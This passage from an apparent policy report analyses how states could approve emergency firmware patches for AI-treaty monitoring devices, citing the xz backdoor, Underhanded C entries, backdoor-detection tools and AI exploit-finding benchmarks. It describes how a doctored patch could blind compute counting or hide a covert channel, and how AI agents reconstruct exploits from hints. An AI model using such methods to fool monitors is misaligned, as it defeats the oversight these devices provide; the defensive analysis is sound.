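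Suppose one hidden change in ten fools every reviewer, which is close to the 9 percent of flaws that all eight agents missed. If each reviewer still misses 30 percent of hidden changes overall, each must miss 22 percent of the other nine-tenths. A doctored patch now passes 17 percent of the time for k = 3, 10.9 percent for k = 4 and 10.0 percent for k = 5. The fifth signature still adds ten days, but it now lowers the chance of passing a doctored patch by less than one percentage point.

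If anything, this example overstates the benefit of an extra signature, because it implies a correlation of 0.26 between two reviewers' mistakes, lower than the one Kohli measured. A patch author who knows which tools the approvers use could also test hidden changes against those tools and submit only one that passes. An extra signature would then help only if it came from a state that reviews the code differently.

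### Approvers who delay on purpose

So far we have assumed that every approver tries to answer. If one of the five never does, the k signatures must come from the other four. For k = 3, the average wait rises from 7.8 to 10.8 days and the chance of exploitation from 31 to 39 percent. For k = 4, all four must sign, which takes 20.8 days on average and leaves a 59 percent chance of exploitation, and for k = 5 the patch never passes.

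When two states stall, a rule of four signatures fails completely. A rule of three still works, but the average wait is 18.3 days and the chance of exploitation is 54 percent.

If all five states must sign, a state that wants delay can say that its review is continuing and choose the date of approval by signing last, without having to refuse and explain why. If only four must sign, one stalling state can only take away the spare signature, since the patch passes once the other four have signed. This is a stronger reason to require only four signatures than the fact that a fifth adds little safety.

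### A hazard that jumps when the patch circulates

A 5 percent daily hazard might suit a flaw that is hard to find. Once five governments hold the patch, that figure is probably too low, because Xiao and colleagues saw an AI model build an exploit from a patch in under an hour. Not everyone who can exploit a flaw will do so at once, so suppose sharing the patch raises the hazard to 25 percent a day.

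| Signatures required | Exploited before approval, 5% hazard | Exploited before approval, 25% hazard | Average days under attack, 5% hazard | Average days under attack, 25% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 78% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 45% | 90% | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 63% | 97% | 10.2 | 18.9 |

The last two columns give the average time between the first attack and approval, counting patches with no attack as zero days. At a hazard of 5 percent, the fifth signature raises the chance of exploitation by 18 points. At 25 percent, it raises that chance by only 7 points, because somebody has probably exploited the flaw already. If the flaw leaks models, much of the damage may be done by then, so further delay does less harm. If the flaw lets a host forge readings, every further day helps the host, and the fifth signature gives it almost ten more days.

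The chance of exploitation depends only on the hazard multiplied by the average review time. If the hazard rises fivefold, reviewers have to work five times as fast to keep the risk the same. For k = 3, each state would have to answer in two days on average instead of ten to bring the risk back to 31 percent. Dropping from four signatures to three lowers the risk by only 12 percentage points at the higher hazard, so faster reviewers help far more than a lower threshold. States can do much of the preparation before the patch circulates, while the flaw is still comparatively hard to find, by keeping reviewers on call and building their testing tools.

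Devices also remain exposed after approval, until the fix is installed. In the earlier example, the last device received the fix 90 days after approval. Even with a hazard of only 5 percent, somebody would almost certainly exploit the flaw on a device still waiting for it, whether the rule required three signatures or five. If installation took a week instead, the chance of exploitation before the last device had the fix would be 51 percent for k = 3, 61 percent for k = 4 and 74 percent for k = 5. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a model of ordinary software. Installation was the main delay, so speeding it up protected more systems than writing patches faster.

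### Patching too early or too late

System administrators have long faced a version of this choice, because a rushed patch can break the machine it is supposed to protect. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) treats the choice as a calculation that compares two expected costs on each day t after a patch's release.

The cost of patching is the work of installing the patch, plus the probability that it is faulty multiplied by the cost of recovering from a faulty patch. The cost of not patching is the probability of a break-in multiplied by the cost of recovering from one. Doubt about the patch shrinks as other people install it without trouble, while the risk of a break-in grows as attack tools spread. The administrator should patch on the first day when patching costs no more than waiting. If installation itself costs almost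 nothing, the rule becomes:

p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t)

Here p_fail is the probability that the patch is faulty, p_breach is the probability of a break-in without it, and C is how many times worse a break-in is than a bad patch.

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from a public list of vulnerabilities, dating from 1999 to 2001. Twenty-four entries had no patch to study. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 (18 percent) of the patches for the other 112, and three of the replacements were faulty too. Half of the 20 faults were found within 17.5 days, but one took 500. Shostack, a co-author, later summarised the result as about one patch in six replaced at some point, mostly within about 30 days.

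Beattie and colleagues recommended patching at either 10 or 30 days, because the curve of resolved problems bent at those points. They warned that the bends might be due to chance, since they had so few cases.

Beattie and colleagues also had no reliable figures for p_breach, which varies from site to site, so they based the 10 and 30 days only on the record of faulty patches. That gap has since become more important. Waiting that long makes sense if a break-in during the first weeks is unlikely.

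The greater the risk of a break-in, the sooner it makes sense to patch. For a rough calculation, suppose 18 percent of patches are faulty, half of the remaining faults come to light every 17.5 days, and a break-in does as much harm as a bad patch. With a 0.5 percent daily hazard of a break-in, the best time to patch under the rule is after about 18 days, between the two recommended dates. At 5 percent, it is after 3.4 days, and at 25 percent, after about 18 hours. If a break-in does more harm than a bad patch, all of these dates move earlier.

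Later evidence on skilled attackers also favours fast updates. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) compiled more than 350 campaigns by 86 hacking groups between 2008 and 2020, and calculated how organisations with different update habits would have fared. For five common Windows programs, the odds of compromise were 4.9 times as high after a one-month delay as with immediate updates, and 9.1 times as high after three months. Even an organisation that updated immediately would have fallen to between 14 and 33 percent of attacks. These groups attacked ordinary office software, so the ratios are at best a rough guide for a sealed device.

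The case for waiting is even weaker for treaty devices than for the administrators' machines. Delay helped an administrator because thousands of other people installed the patch first and reported problems. Beattie and colleagues joked in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. When every treaty device is waiting for the same signatures, nobody installs the patch first and finds its faults. A deliberate change would probably cause no visible trouble anyway, because its author would design it that way. Waiting ten days therefore improves safety only if reviewers spend the time examining the code, or if a few devices run the patch under close observation.

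The approving states could also review fewer updates. Di Tizio and colleagues found that an organisation could install only the versions that fixed publicly known flaws, 12 percent of all updates, without significantly changing its odds of compromise. A treaty that limited firmware updates in the same way would give reviewers more time for each patch and a dishonest author fewer chances to hide something.

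## What could a patch smuggle in, and would reviewers notice?

In the model of five approvers, each reviewer misses a hidden change 30 percent of the time, which may be optimistic. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues found that developers who knew they were looking for security flaws missed one planted flaw 38 percent of the time and another 54 percent of the time. If every approver missed half of all hidden changes, a doctored patch would collect at least four of five signatures 19 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. Automated tools have done better in some tests, but they are weakest against a small error in a calculation, which a cheating state would probably choose.

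### What a dishonest author would want

An obvious use of a malicious patch is to create a blind spot in the monitoring. In the earlier example, version 8 repairs the code that merges logs from other chips. The same patch could make that code drop part of the count whenever a log has an unusual feature that the patch author's government knows how to produce. That government could then train a larger model than the agreement allows, and its devices would still certify the run. All other logs would merge correctly, so ordinary use would not reveal the change.

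A patch author who cares more about other states' secrets could add a covert channel, a way of hiding information in messages that look normal. The device monitors the host's chips, and the host allows its reports to leave the building. Such a channel would be slow. If the author could hide 32 bits in each report, and 10,000 devices each sent one report an hour, they would leak just under a megabyte a day. Copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 2,800 years at that rate, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in eight reports. The main danger is therefore leaking keys or small facts, such as how much computing a training run used.

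A patch could introduce a new security flaw that would let the author's government take over devices later, and an honest programmer could have made the same mistake. The author could also block the reported attack but leave open a second route to the same flaw, without adding any suspicious code. Reviewers would notice the second route only if they understood the original flaw thoroughly.

Any of these changes also puts the author's own government at risk, because its devices run the same firmware. A rival that discovers a blind spot can use it too. The author can prevent this by making the change respond only to a secret key, but code that checks for a key is much harder to pass off as a mistake.

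### Urgency as cover: the xz backdoor

In 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in xz, a free compression program that many versions of Linux include. It would have let the attacker run commands on other people's servers without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces more than two years of preparation. In October 2021, Jia Tan began sending useful patches to xz, which an unpaid volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained. From April 2022, several people, probably invented, complained that Collin was too slow to accept the patches. He gradually shared control, and by the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly.

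The first version of xz with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024. On 4 March, Red Hat's versions of Linux began to show memory errors caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan published a decoy fix on 8 March. The next day, Jia Tan made the real repair by replacing the test files with ones that contained an updated backdoor, saying the new files would be easier to reproduce. A new version of xz came out the same day. On 25 March, somebody with no other presence on the internet urged Debian, another version of Linux, to adopt the new version, and Debian did so two days later.

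Jia Tan used a real bug as a reason to install a second backdoor within five days of the first error reports. Treaty approvers would face similar pressure, with more at stake if they refused. They might also look for the wrong thing. Braz and colleagues found that only 3 percent of developers given no instruction about security found one flaw and 21 percent found the other, compared with 46 percent and 62 percent of those given the instruction. A reviewer whose main task is to confirm that a patch closes a known hole may behave more like the developers who weren't given the instruction.

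Haste probably makes reviewers more likely to miss flaws. Developers who spent longer on the review found one of the two flaws more often, and those who were interrupted found it less often. Neither time nor interruptions had a clear effect on whether they found the other flaw. The developers also chose their own pace, so those who took longer may have found more because they were more careful, not because they had more time.

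Whoever writes the patch may have more time than the reviewers. A government that discovers a flaw in secret can spend a year preparing a doctored patch, then report the flaw and offer the fix in the same week.

No reviewer caught the xz backdoor by reading the code. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the first clues were memory errors and slow logins. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor installed. Approvers could look for such clues by measuring how long the old and new firmware take to process the same data.

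### Hidden flaws in warhead verification code

The Underhanded C Contest challenged programmers to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) describes a task much like writing treaty verification firmware. Two imaginary countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads. Inspectors scan each warhead to check that it is real, but the scan contains design secrets, so a computer compares it with a reference scan and shows the inspectors only "yes" or "no". Entrants wrote the comparison function, which had to work properly in general but answer "yes" for a fake warhead under conditions that the host country could bring about.

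The contest drew more than 40 entries. The judges gave extra points for short, readable code and for flaws that could pass as honest mistakes if discovered. The winner published the 66-line program with an explanation in *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016). A definition in one file makes two parts of the program use different formats for the measurements. The comparison then ignores half of the scan and barely distinguishes a large amount of nuclear material from a small one. The rest of the code follows a textbook method. A host could exploit the flaw without touching the computer, by choosing the right materials for the fake warhead.

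Some of the runners-up were just as hard to spot. One flaw was a single missing letter. Another appeared only after the program had compared several warheads, so a short acceptance test would have missed it. Others relied on the host changing the computer's clock or the number of processors available. Craver reports that inspection experts could not completely rule out such tampering, because the host has custody of the machines. The host also has custody of the devices in an AI agreement.

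The contest shows that skilled programmers can hide such a flaw in a very short program. But it doesn't measure how often reviewers would miss one, because the judges knew every entry contained a flaw. Entrants also wrote their programs from scratch over three months, while a patch author has to hide a change in code the approvers already know.

Reviewers can learn from the contest too. About a third of the entries used the same trick, which Craver thinks every programmer should know. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler 2020) examined samples from several such contests and found that many exploited a small number of familiar mistakes, so simple measures such as heeding compiler warnings could reduce the risk significantly. But many winning entries in a cryptography contest used highly technical weaknesses that only specialists would recognise, and verification firmware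 depends heavily on cryptography.

The developers of Solidity, a programming language for blockchain contracts, used the entries in another contest to improve their compiler's warnings. States could do the same by holding a contest on their own firmware before an emergency. In 2016, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* noted that no standards existed for writing and reviewing arms control verification code.

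### How often do reviewers find hidden changes?

In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 150 developers each reviewed one code change with two planted flaws. The code wrote sensitive information to a log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Some developers also received a security checklist, but they did not do significantly better than those told only to focus on security, even when the checklist had seven items tailored to the code. Government auditors would probably outperform these volunteers, whose reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. But both flaws were of well-known types, and a dishonest patch author would choose something less familiar.

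Automated comparison did better in a test by Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*. Their tool, Lily, uses fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. Lily records which services each input causes the program to request from the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if two conditions hold:

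- The combination of services is abnormal for the new version.
- The old version does not produce that combination from the same input.

Kokkonis and colleagues planted backdoors in 13 programs and limited each test of Lily to ten minutes. Lily caught the backdoor in 90 percent of runs on single code changes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent, and in 83 percent of runs on complete new releases, with a false-alarm rate of 4.3 percent. It also reduces the amount of code that people have to read. For one real backdoor from 2011, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

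Fuzzing is partly random, so the same tool can succeed in one run and fail in the next. For one program, Lily found the backdoor in only 39 percent of runs on complete releases. If five states each ran it once with those odds, at least one would find the backdoor about 92 percent of the time. Adding runs would help much more here than adding AI reviewers that all miss the same flaws.

More runs, however many, would not help against a blind spot that only produces a wrong count. Kokkonis and colleagues assume that a meaningful backdoor must request services from the operating system, which is reasonable if the attacker wants to control a server. But a treaty device that reports too few operations requests the same services as one that reports the right number, so a tool for such devices would have to compare the reported numbers.

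*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test for AI agents. They received compiled server programs and tools for taking binaries apart, but no source code. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the February results, solved 49 percent of the backdoor tasks, although the researchers had made little effort to hide the backdoors. Across the models, 28 percent of checks on clean programs produced a false alarm.

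In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the planted code, which ran any command that arrived in a certain kind of network message, but classified it as a normal feature of the program without checking where the command came from. An author could also get a hidden change past human reviewers by giving it a plausible purpose.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page for the same benchmark, shows that false-alarm rates vary widely between AI models. The table below combines two of its results with Lily's. The last column assumes, as in the earlier model, that one patch in 20 is doctored.

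| Method | Backdoors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, single code changes | 90% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Lily, complete releases | 83% | 4.3% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, binaries | 49% | 17% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (extra-high setting), binaries | 46% | 0% | 100% |

The last row is less certain than it looks, because the benchmark has only 33 tasks and just some of them involve clean programs. All of these models are several releases old, and newer ones probably do better. An approver's AI would also have an easier task, because it would have the source code and the previous version. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested on source code missed 22 to 25 percent of flaws at best, though nobody had hidden those flaws deliberately.

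False alarms matter because someone must investigate each one while the devices remain open to attack. Grabowski and colleagues want a false alarm rate below 0.001 percent for practical malware detection. Approvers could accept a much higher rate, since they would review only a few patches a year and could have experts examine every alarm.

### Making a patch easier to check

Lily's results suggest that small changes are easier to vet than complete releases. The approvers could therefore require an emergency patch to fix one flaw and nothing else. The patch's author would declare in advance which functions the patch changes and how their behaviour should differ, and the approvers would reject anything outside that scope.

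A size limit alone would not stop a determined author. Wheeler recalls that in 2003 somebody tried to sabotage the core of Linux with code that had one equals sign where it should have had two. The scope also has to cover the patch's effects, because a reviewer who checks only the declared lines could miss something like Åkesson's definition, which is in one file and does its damage in another.

**Comparing builds.** States can catch many such effects by compiling the old and new versions and listing every function whose machine code differs. If a patch changed a shared definition, most functions that depend on it would appear on the list, whether or not they were in the declared scope. A compiler may also rearrange code that nobody has edited, so states would have to agree on one compiler and a tool that ignores harmless differences.

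A reviewer who can compare a patch with the old version has a large advantage. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces David Wagner's account of an experiment in which reviewers looked for a bug planted in voting software. They knew it was within a marked region of 100 lines. Wagner withheld the original code from people who later wanted to try the exercise, because comparing the two versions would have quickly exposed the bug.

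The approvers also have to compare the right files. Freund found that part of the xz backdoor was in the release package but not in the public source code. States that built the program from the public source would have obtained a different binary, but a reproducible build from the release package would have reproduced the backdoor. The rest of the backdoor was in test files that looked like meaningless data, so approvers should not allow unreadable data anywhere the build process can use it.

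An author can also spread a hidden change over several patches. In June 2023, eight months before the xz attack, the xz maintainer, Lasse Collin, accepted what looked like a speed improvement, and the backdoor later relied on it. Reviewers therefore need to compare the patched firmware with the last version that passed a full audit, as well as with the version it replaces.

**Proving that nothing else changed.** Comparison shows where the code differs, and a mathematical proof can show that the difference is harmless. Suppose version 8 should reject any log longer than a limit L and otherwise behave exactly like version 7. The author would have to prove two statements:

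1. For every log no longer than L, and every possible state of the device's memory, the two versions give the same output and leave the memory in the same state.
2. For every longer log, version 8 reports an error and leaves the count unchanged.

Each state can check the proof with its own software, so nobody has to trust the author. The two statements cover every possible log. If version 8 dropped part of the count for some unusual log within the limit, the first statement would be false and the proof would fail.

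The approvers would still have to read the statements carefully. The second one has a gap, because if the device leaves the count unchanged when a log is too long, a host could send overlong logs on purpose to keep operations out of the count. The device should probably refuse to certify the run instead. The proof also doesn't cover flaws that version 7 already had, or properties that the statements leave out, such as whether the timing of reports could be used as a covert channel. And the proof has to apply to the binary, unless the states trust the compiler.

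Preparing such a proof could take longer than writing the fix. States could save time by producing a mathematical description of the firmware when they first approve it, so that an emergency proof needs to cover only the changed part.

Regression tests check that a new version still handles old cases correctly, but an author who knows the tests can design a hidden change that passes them. Wagner, for example, chose a bug that would survive the standard tests election officials run before a vote. Each state should therefore write its own tests and keep them secret until the author has submitted the patch. It could publish a hash of the tests beforehand to prove it did not invent a failing test afterwards. Version 7 should also have to pass every test unrelated to the flaw, because otherwise a state could block any patch with an impossible test.

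Even secret tests can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If a hidden change responds to just one 64-bit value, a billion random tests a second for a year would have a 0.2 percent chance of triggering it. A fuzzer does better than random testing because it keeps any input that reaches new code and builds on it. But a cryptographic check such as the one in xz can block the fuzzer, since a nearly correct guess gets no further than a bad one. A fuzzer also needs a good test set-up. Lily's runs reached only about 32 percent of the relevant code on average, although the most modern set-ups usually reached nearly all of it.

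Five national AI reviewers that do the same job may share most of their blind spots, so they could be more useful with different jobs. One state's AI might look for suspicious code in the source, another's might examine only the binary, and a third's might try to build an attack on version 8. One should also read the source without its comments. Wheeler quotes a JavaScript contest organiser who found it easier to skip code with a good comment above it.

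Human reviewers could save time by questioning the patch's developer. In Wagner's experiment, the reviewers treated the voting software's developers as adversaries who might lie, but the developers promised to answer truthfully about any fact the reviewers could check for themselves, such as how a function behaves. Approvers could adopt the same rule and verify a random sample of the answers.

### Giving every device the same firmware

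These reviews don't protect devices that receive different firmware from the version the approvers examined. If three of five signatures are enough, three allied states could secretly sign a special version for a rival's devices, and the other two approvers would never see it. A thief who stole three signing keys could do the same.

A transparency log would expose any special version of an update that allies tried to hide from a rival. The log is a public list of every release. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. Web browsers already use such logs to check the certificates that identify websites. A treaty device would install an update only if it came with enough signatures and proof that it was in the log. The allies would therefore have to publish their special version, where the rival could find it.

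The proof can be very short. The log's operator hashes each release, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, called the root, represents the entire log. Changing any past release would change the root. To prove that a release is in a log of 1,024, the operator supplies ten hashes, one for each round of pairing. The device uses them to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one. The hash function must be secure, because with one as weak as that in EntrySign, a forged release could match the log entry of a genuine one.

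A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show the special version only to the devices it targets. States can prevent this by signing each new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If k of n states must sign, any two groups of signers share at least 2k − n members. With k = 4 and n = 5, they share at least three, so if no more than two states cheat, at least one honest state would have to sign both logs, and it would refuse. With k = 3, the groups might share only one state, and that state might cheat. Checking a root requires no code review, so a computer can do it in seconds.

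The log shows that every device got the same firmware, but that firmware may still be harmful. The xz backdoor was in public releases and activated only on certain types of Linux system. A logged update could likewise contain code that reads a device's serial number and undercounts only in one country. Designers can make this harder by preventing most of the firmware from reading anything that identifies the device or its location.

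A public log could also help attackers if it revealed a fix before the devices had installed it, so the log might at first contain only the hash of each release. Once the states publish the full release, anyone can check it against that hash. If a researcher finds a hidden change years later, the patch's author cannot substitute a clean copy and deny the change, because the copy's hash would not match the one in the log.

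## Can states review a fix without learning how to exploit the flaw?

States mostly can't review a fix without learning how to exploit the flaw. To judge whether version 8 fixes the flaw in the log-merging code, a reviewer has to know what the flaw is. The best test is to confirm that an attack that works on version 7 fails on version 8, and anyone who runs that test has a working exploit. States can still control who learns about the flaw, in what order, and how long before the devices have the fix, but doing so makes the reviews weaker or more hurried.

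Makers of ordinary software rely on an embargo. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is to keep the details of a flaw private until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves. An embargo suits a group whose members all want the flaw fixed, but under k-of-n approval the group includes the states most likely to exploit it.

### How small a hint is enough

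Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, shared a security fix for discussion in August 2026. Such discussions normally take a few days, and he considers a release within a week or two reasonable. But within about ten minutes, a website began receiving probes for disguised file paths, according to a post quoted in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026). Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories. Scanners try such paths on websites all the time, so the timing could be partly coincidence.

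More importantly for a treaty, Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). One model, Claude Fable, refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. This was one expert who knew the software well and could recognise the right answer, but a government's reviewers would have the same advantages.

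A patched binary can reveal the flaw it fixes. In April 2026 the company behind cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, told hosting providers only that attackers could bypass its login, and released the patched build about four hours later. rfxn's *cpanel sessionscribe field notes* describes how defenders worked out the flaw from that build the same evening. A public exploit appeared 27 hours after the original notice. The state hosting a treaty device also receives the patched binary, even if the review was secret, because its operators have to install it.

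### The PHP embargo

About 70 percent of websites whose server language is known use PHP. In October 2026, an embargo on two PHP flaws broke down just before the fix came out. The flaws could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the underlying problem to 2024, when a developer noticed its first signs. The security team drew up several possible fixes, each with drawbacks, and tried to choose one by consensus. Nobody knew of a practical attack, the few experts had other work, and the effort stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure, and the team is now moving to majority decisions.

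Researchers then found practical attacks. The table combines the Foundation's account, including the part Willison quotes, with records from servers set up as decoys for attackers. In a post on Amazon's security blog, CJ Moses reported the earliest known attempt. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a separate set of decoys.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif reports an attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same root cause |
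| 24 August | A third team, at the security firm Wiz, reports further attacks |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers circulate online without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project announces the coming fix and moves the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack |
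| 20 October, 21:57 | An OffSeq decoy receives its first request resembling an exploit |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fix |

Nobody has established how the attacker behind the 17 October attempt learned of the flaws, so the attempt does not prove that the attacker relied on a leak. Three research teams had reported the same root cause within two weeks, so a fourth party could have found it without help. Calif's video is a known leak, and the Foundation believes that it sped up the development of exploits.

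Poireault (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that Amazon could not tell whether the attempts before the release would have succeeded against real systems, and OffSeq's decoys could only record requests. The release had a much larger effect. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before it, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Some later attacks succeeded. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes one campaign to a suspected China-linked group that used AI to help build its exploit.

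The case also gives some support to confidential review. Although several organisations knew about the flaws throughout, the earliest known attempt to exploit them came 67 days after Calif's report. But all of those organisations wanted the flaws kept secret until users had the fix, and states approving a treaty patch might not want that.

### Reviewers who answer to governments

Microsoft has dealt with this problem for years. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws in its products before the patches come out, so that they can prepare defences. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code for a Windows flaw had appeared online.

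The evidence of a leak is weaker in a more famous case, the July 2025 attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint document servers. Microsoft linked some of the hackers to the Chinese state. It had told programme members about the flaws in stages from 24 June, and it dated the earliest attempts to 7 July, the day before its first patches. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the details. Microsoft declined to discuss its findings, so the leak remained a suspicion. In August Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, and would instead give them a general written description at the same time as the patch. This made those companies' defensive work harder because they could no longer test their products against the real attack.

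China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, require a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. Reuters reported that in December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a severe flaw that an Alibaba engineer had reported to the software's maintainers.

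In *Sleight of Hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how the ministry's reports reach other agencies, including a part of the Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign espionage. Their work establishes that Chinese intelligence has access to the reports, but showing that spies used a particular report in an attack is much harder. The United States has no equivalent duty for companies, but its government keeps some of the flaws it discovers secret for intelligence use, after an internal review.

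If a Chinese company made the treaty device in the earlier example and learned of the flaw on day 0, the Chinese government would know by day 2, five days before the other approvers received the patch. If the company were only a reviewer and found a second flaw, it could tell the device's supplier but perhaps not the other approvers. A treaty would need an exemption from such disclosure laws, or a rule that anyone who finds a flaw must tell every approver at once.

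### Five ways to share a fix

| Method | Who learns of the flaw first | What reviewers cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Give every approver the patch at once | The author's government, then all approvers together | Anything that takes longer than a short review |
| Publish a hash, then reveal the patch | The author's government | Anything, until the author reveals the patch |
| Review in a sealed facility | The author's government, then a few people from each state | Anything that needs their own laboratories or colleagues |
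| Hide the fix in a routine release | The author's government, then whoever searches the release best | Whether the fix works, since nobody explains its purpose |
| Restrict the device before explaining the flaw | The author's government and the designers of the restriction | Whether the restriction is necessary |

The government whose engineers write the patch comes first in every row because they must understand the flaw to fix it. An international engineering team would weaken that advantage, provided its members did not report to their own governments.

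Simultaneous disclosure takes care, because an approver who receives the patch an hour early could have an exploit an hour early. The author can encrypt the patch and send the encrypted file to all five approvers in advance. Once they have all confirmed receipt, the author publishes the short decryption key at an agreed time. Some states will still be able to turn the patch into an attack faster than others, but none gets a head start by receiving it earlier.

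A short review also makes a leak to outsiders less likely. Suppose 200 people across the five governments see the patch, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per day of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 24 percent over two weeks and 4 percent over two days.

Publishing a hash first stops the author from changing the patch after seeing how the states react, or from giving them different versions:

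1. The author adds a long random number to the patch, hashes the two together and publishes the hash.
2. At the agreed time, the author sends every approver the patch and the random number.
3. Each approver repeats the calculation and checks that it gets the published hash.

A fix may change only a line or two, so without the random number a state could write thousands of plausible fixes, hash each one and look for a match. The hash does reveal that a patch exists, which might prompt a search for the flaw. The author could avoid that by publishing a hash every week, hashing a meaningless file when there is no patch.

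This method requires almost no resources and can be combined with any of the others. On its own, it only delays when the approvers learn about the flaw.

### Reviewing in a sealed room

Under a stricter arrangement, each state would send a few specialists to a guarded building without phones or an internet connection. There they would examine the source code from before and after the patch, build the binary and run their tests. Each team could send out only its decision to sign or refuse.

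Britain tried a similar review with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. From 2010, staff with British security clearance examined the source code of Huawei's equipment at a centre in Banbury. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that the reviewers still could not confirm at scale that the code they had read matched the code running in British networks. A reproducible build and a published hash would let states confirm this for a treaty device. But the centre was meant to protect Britain from Huawei, so it didn't have to stop reviewers from exploiting the flaws they found.

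What reviewers remember is the hardest thing to control. If an AI agent can find the flaw from a rough description, a reviewer could give away the exploit in one sentence after going home. The reviewers would therefore have to stay inside until every device had the fix, which takes 104 days in the earlier example. If licences lasted one week instead of three months, they would have to stay about three weeks, which is unpleasant but possible.

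A team can send a message through the timing of even a simple decision. If it may answer at any hour of a two-week review, it can choose among 336 hours, enough to identify one function in a program with 336 functions. The facility can prevent this by holding all the answers and releasing them together at a fixed time.

A state could send an AI reviewer instead, and the facility could erase it afterwards so that it kept no memory of the flaw. But the state would have to run its model on hardware it didn't control, so it might not send its best one. A refusal without reasons would also be hard to interpret. If each of five AI reviewers independently raised a false alarm on 17 percent of clean patches, the rate for one of the models tested on binaries, a rule requiring four of the five to sign would block about one clean patch in five. People would then have to go into the facility to find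 out why.

A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might one day replace the room. The patch's author could use one to prove that version 8 changes only which logs the device rejects, without revealing which logs those are. The approvers would not learn the flaw, but they also couldn't tell whether the author wanted one country's devices to reject legitimate logs. The device would also have to receive the firmware encrypted, because otherwise the host could compare the two binaries as the cPanel defenders did.

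### Hiding a fix in a routine release

The patch's author could hide the urgent fix among dozens of harmless changes in an ordinary monthly update and explain it only after installation. This might keep a casual observer from finding the flaw, but it is unlikely to stop a government, because the AI models in Anthropic's study worked from changed code without the developers' explanation of the flaw.

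For a treaty, this is probably the worst of the five methods. Approvers need small patches with a declared purpose to notice a hidden change, but here the author deliberately gives them a large update without declaring its purpose. This would make it very easy for a dishonest author to hide a harmful change. Even an honest author would lose the other states' trust once they learned about the concealment. The fix would also wait an average of 15 days for the next monthly release.

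### Restricting the device before explaining why

Some defenders can block an attack before they tell the public what it is. WordPress, a program for running websites, told Cloudflare about two serious flaws before releasing its fixes in July 2026. Cloudflare, which filters traffic on its way to websites, added rules to block the attacks. In *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities*, Molteni, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe these rules and warn that they do not replace the patch. Cloudflare also had protections in place for the PHP flaws before they were made public (Cloudflare, 2026).

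Because the host controls everything that reaches a treaty device, a filter would have to be inside the enclosure, in code that runs before the vulnerable part. States could build in a set of switches and review them years before any emergency. One switch might make the device reject unusually long logs, and another might stop it from merging logs at all. In an emergency, the approvers would vote to turn on a switch without seeing the flaw.

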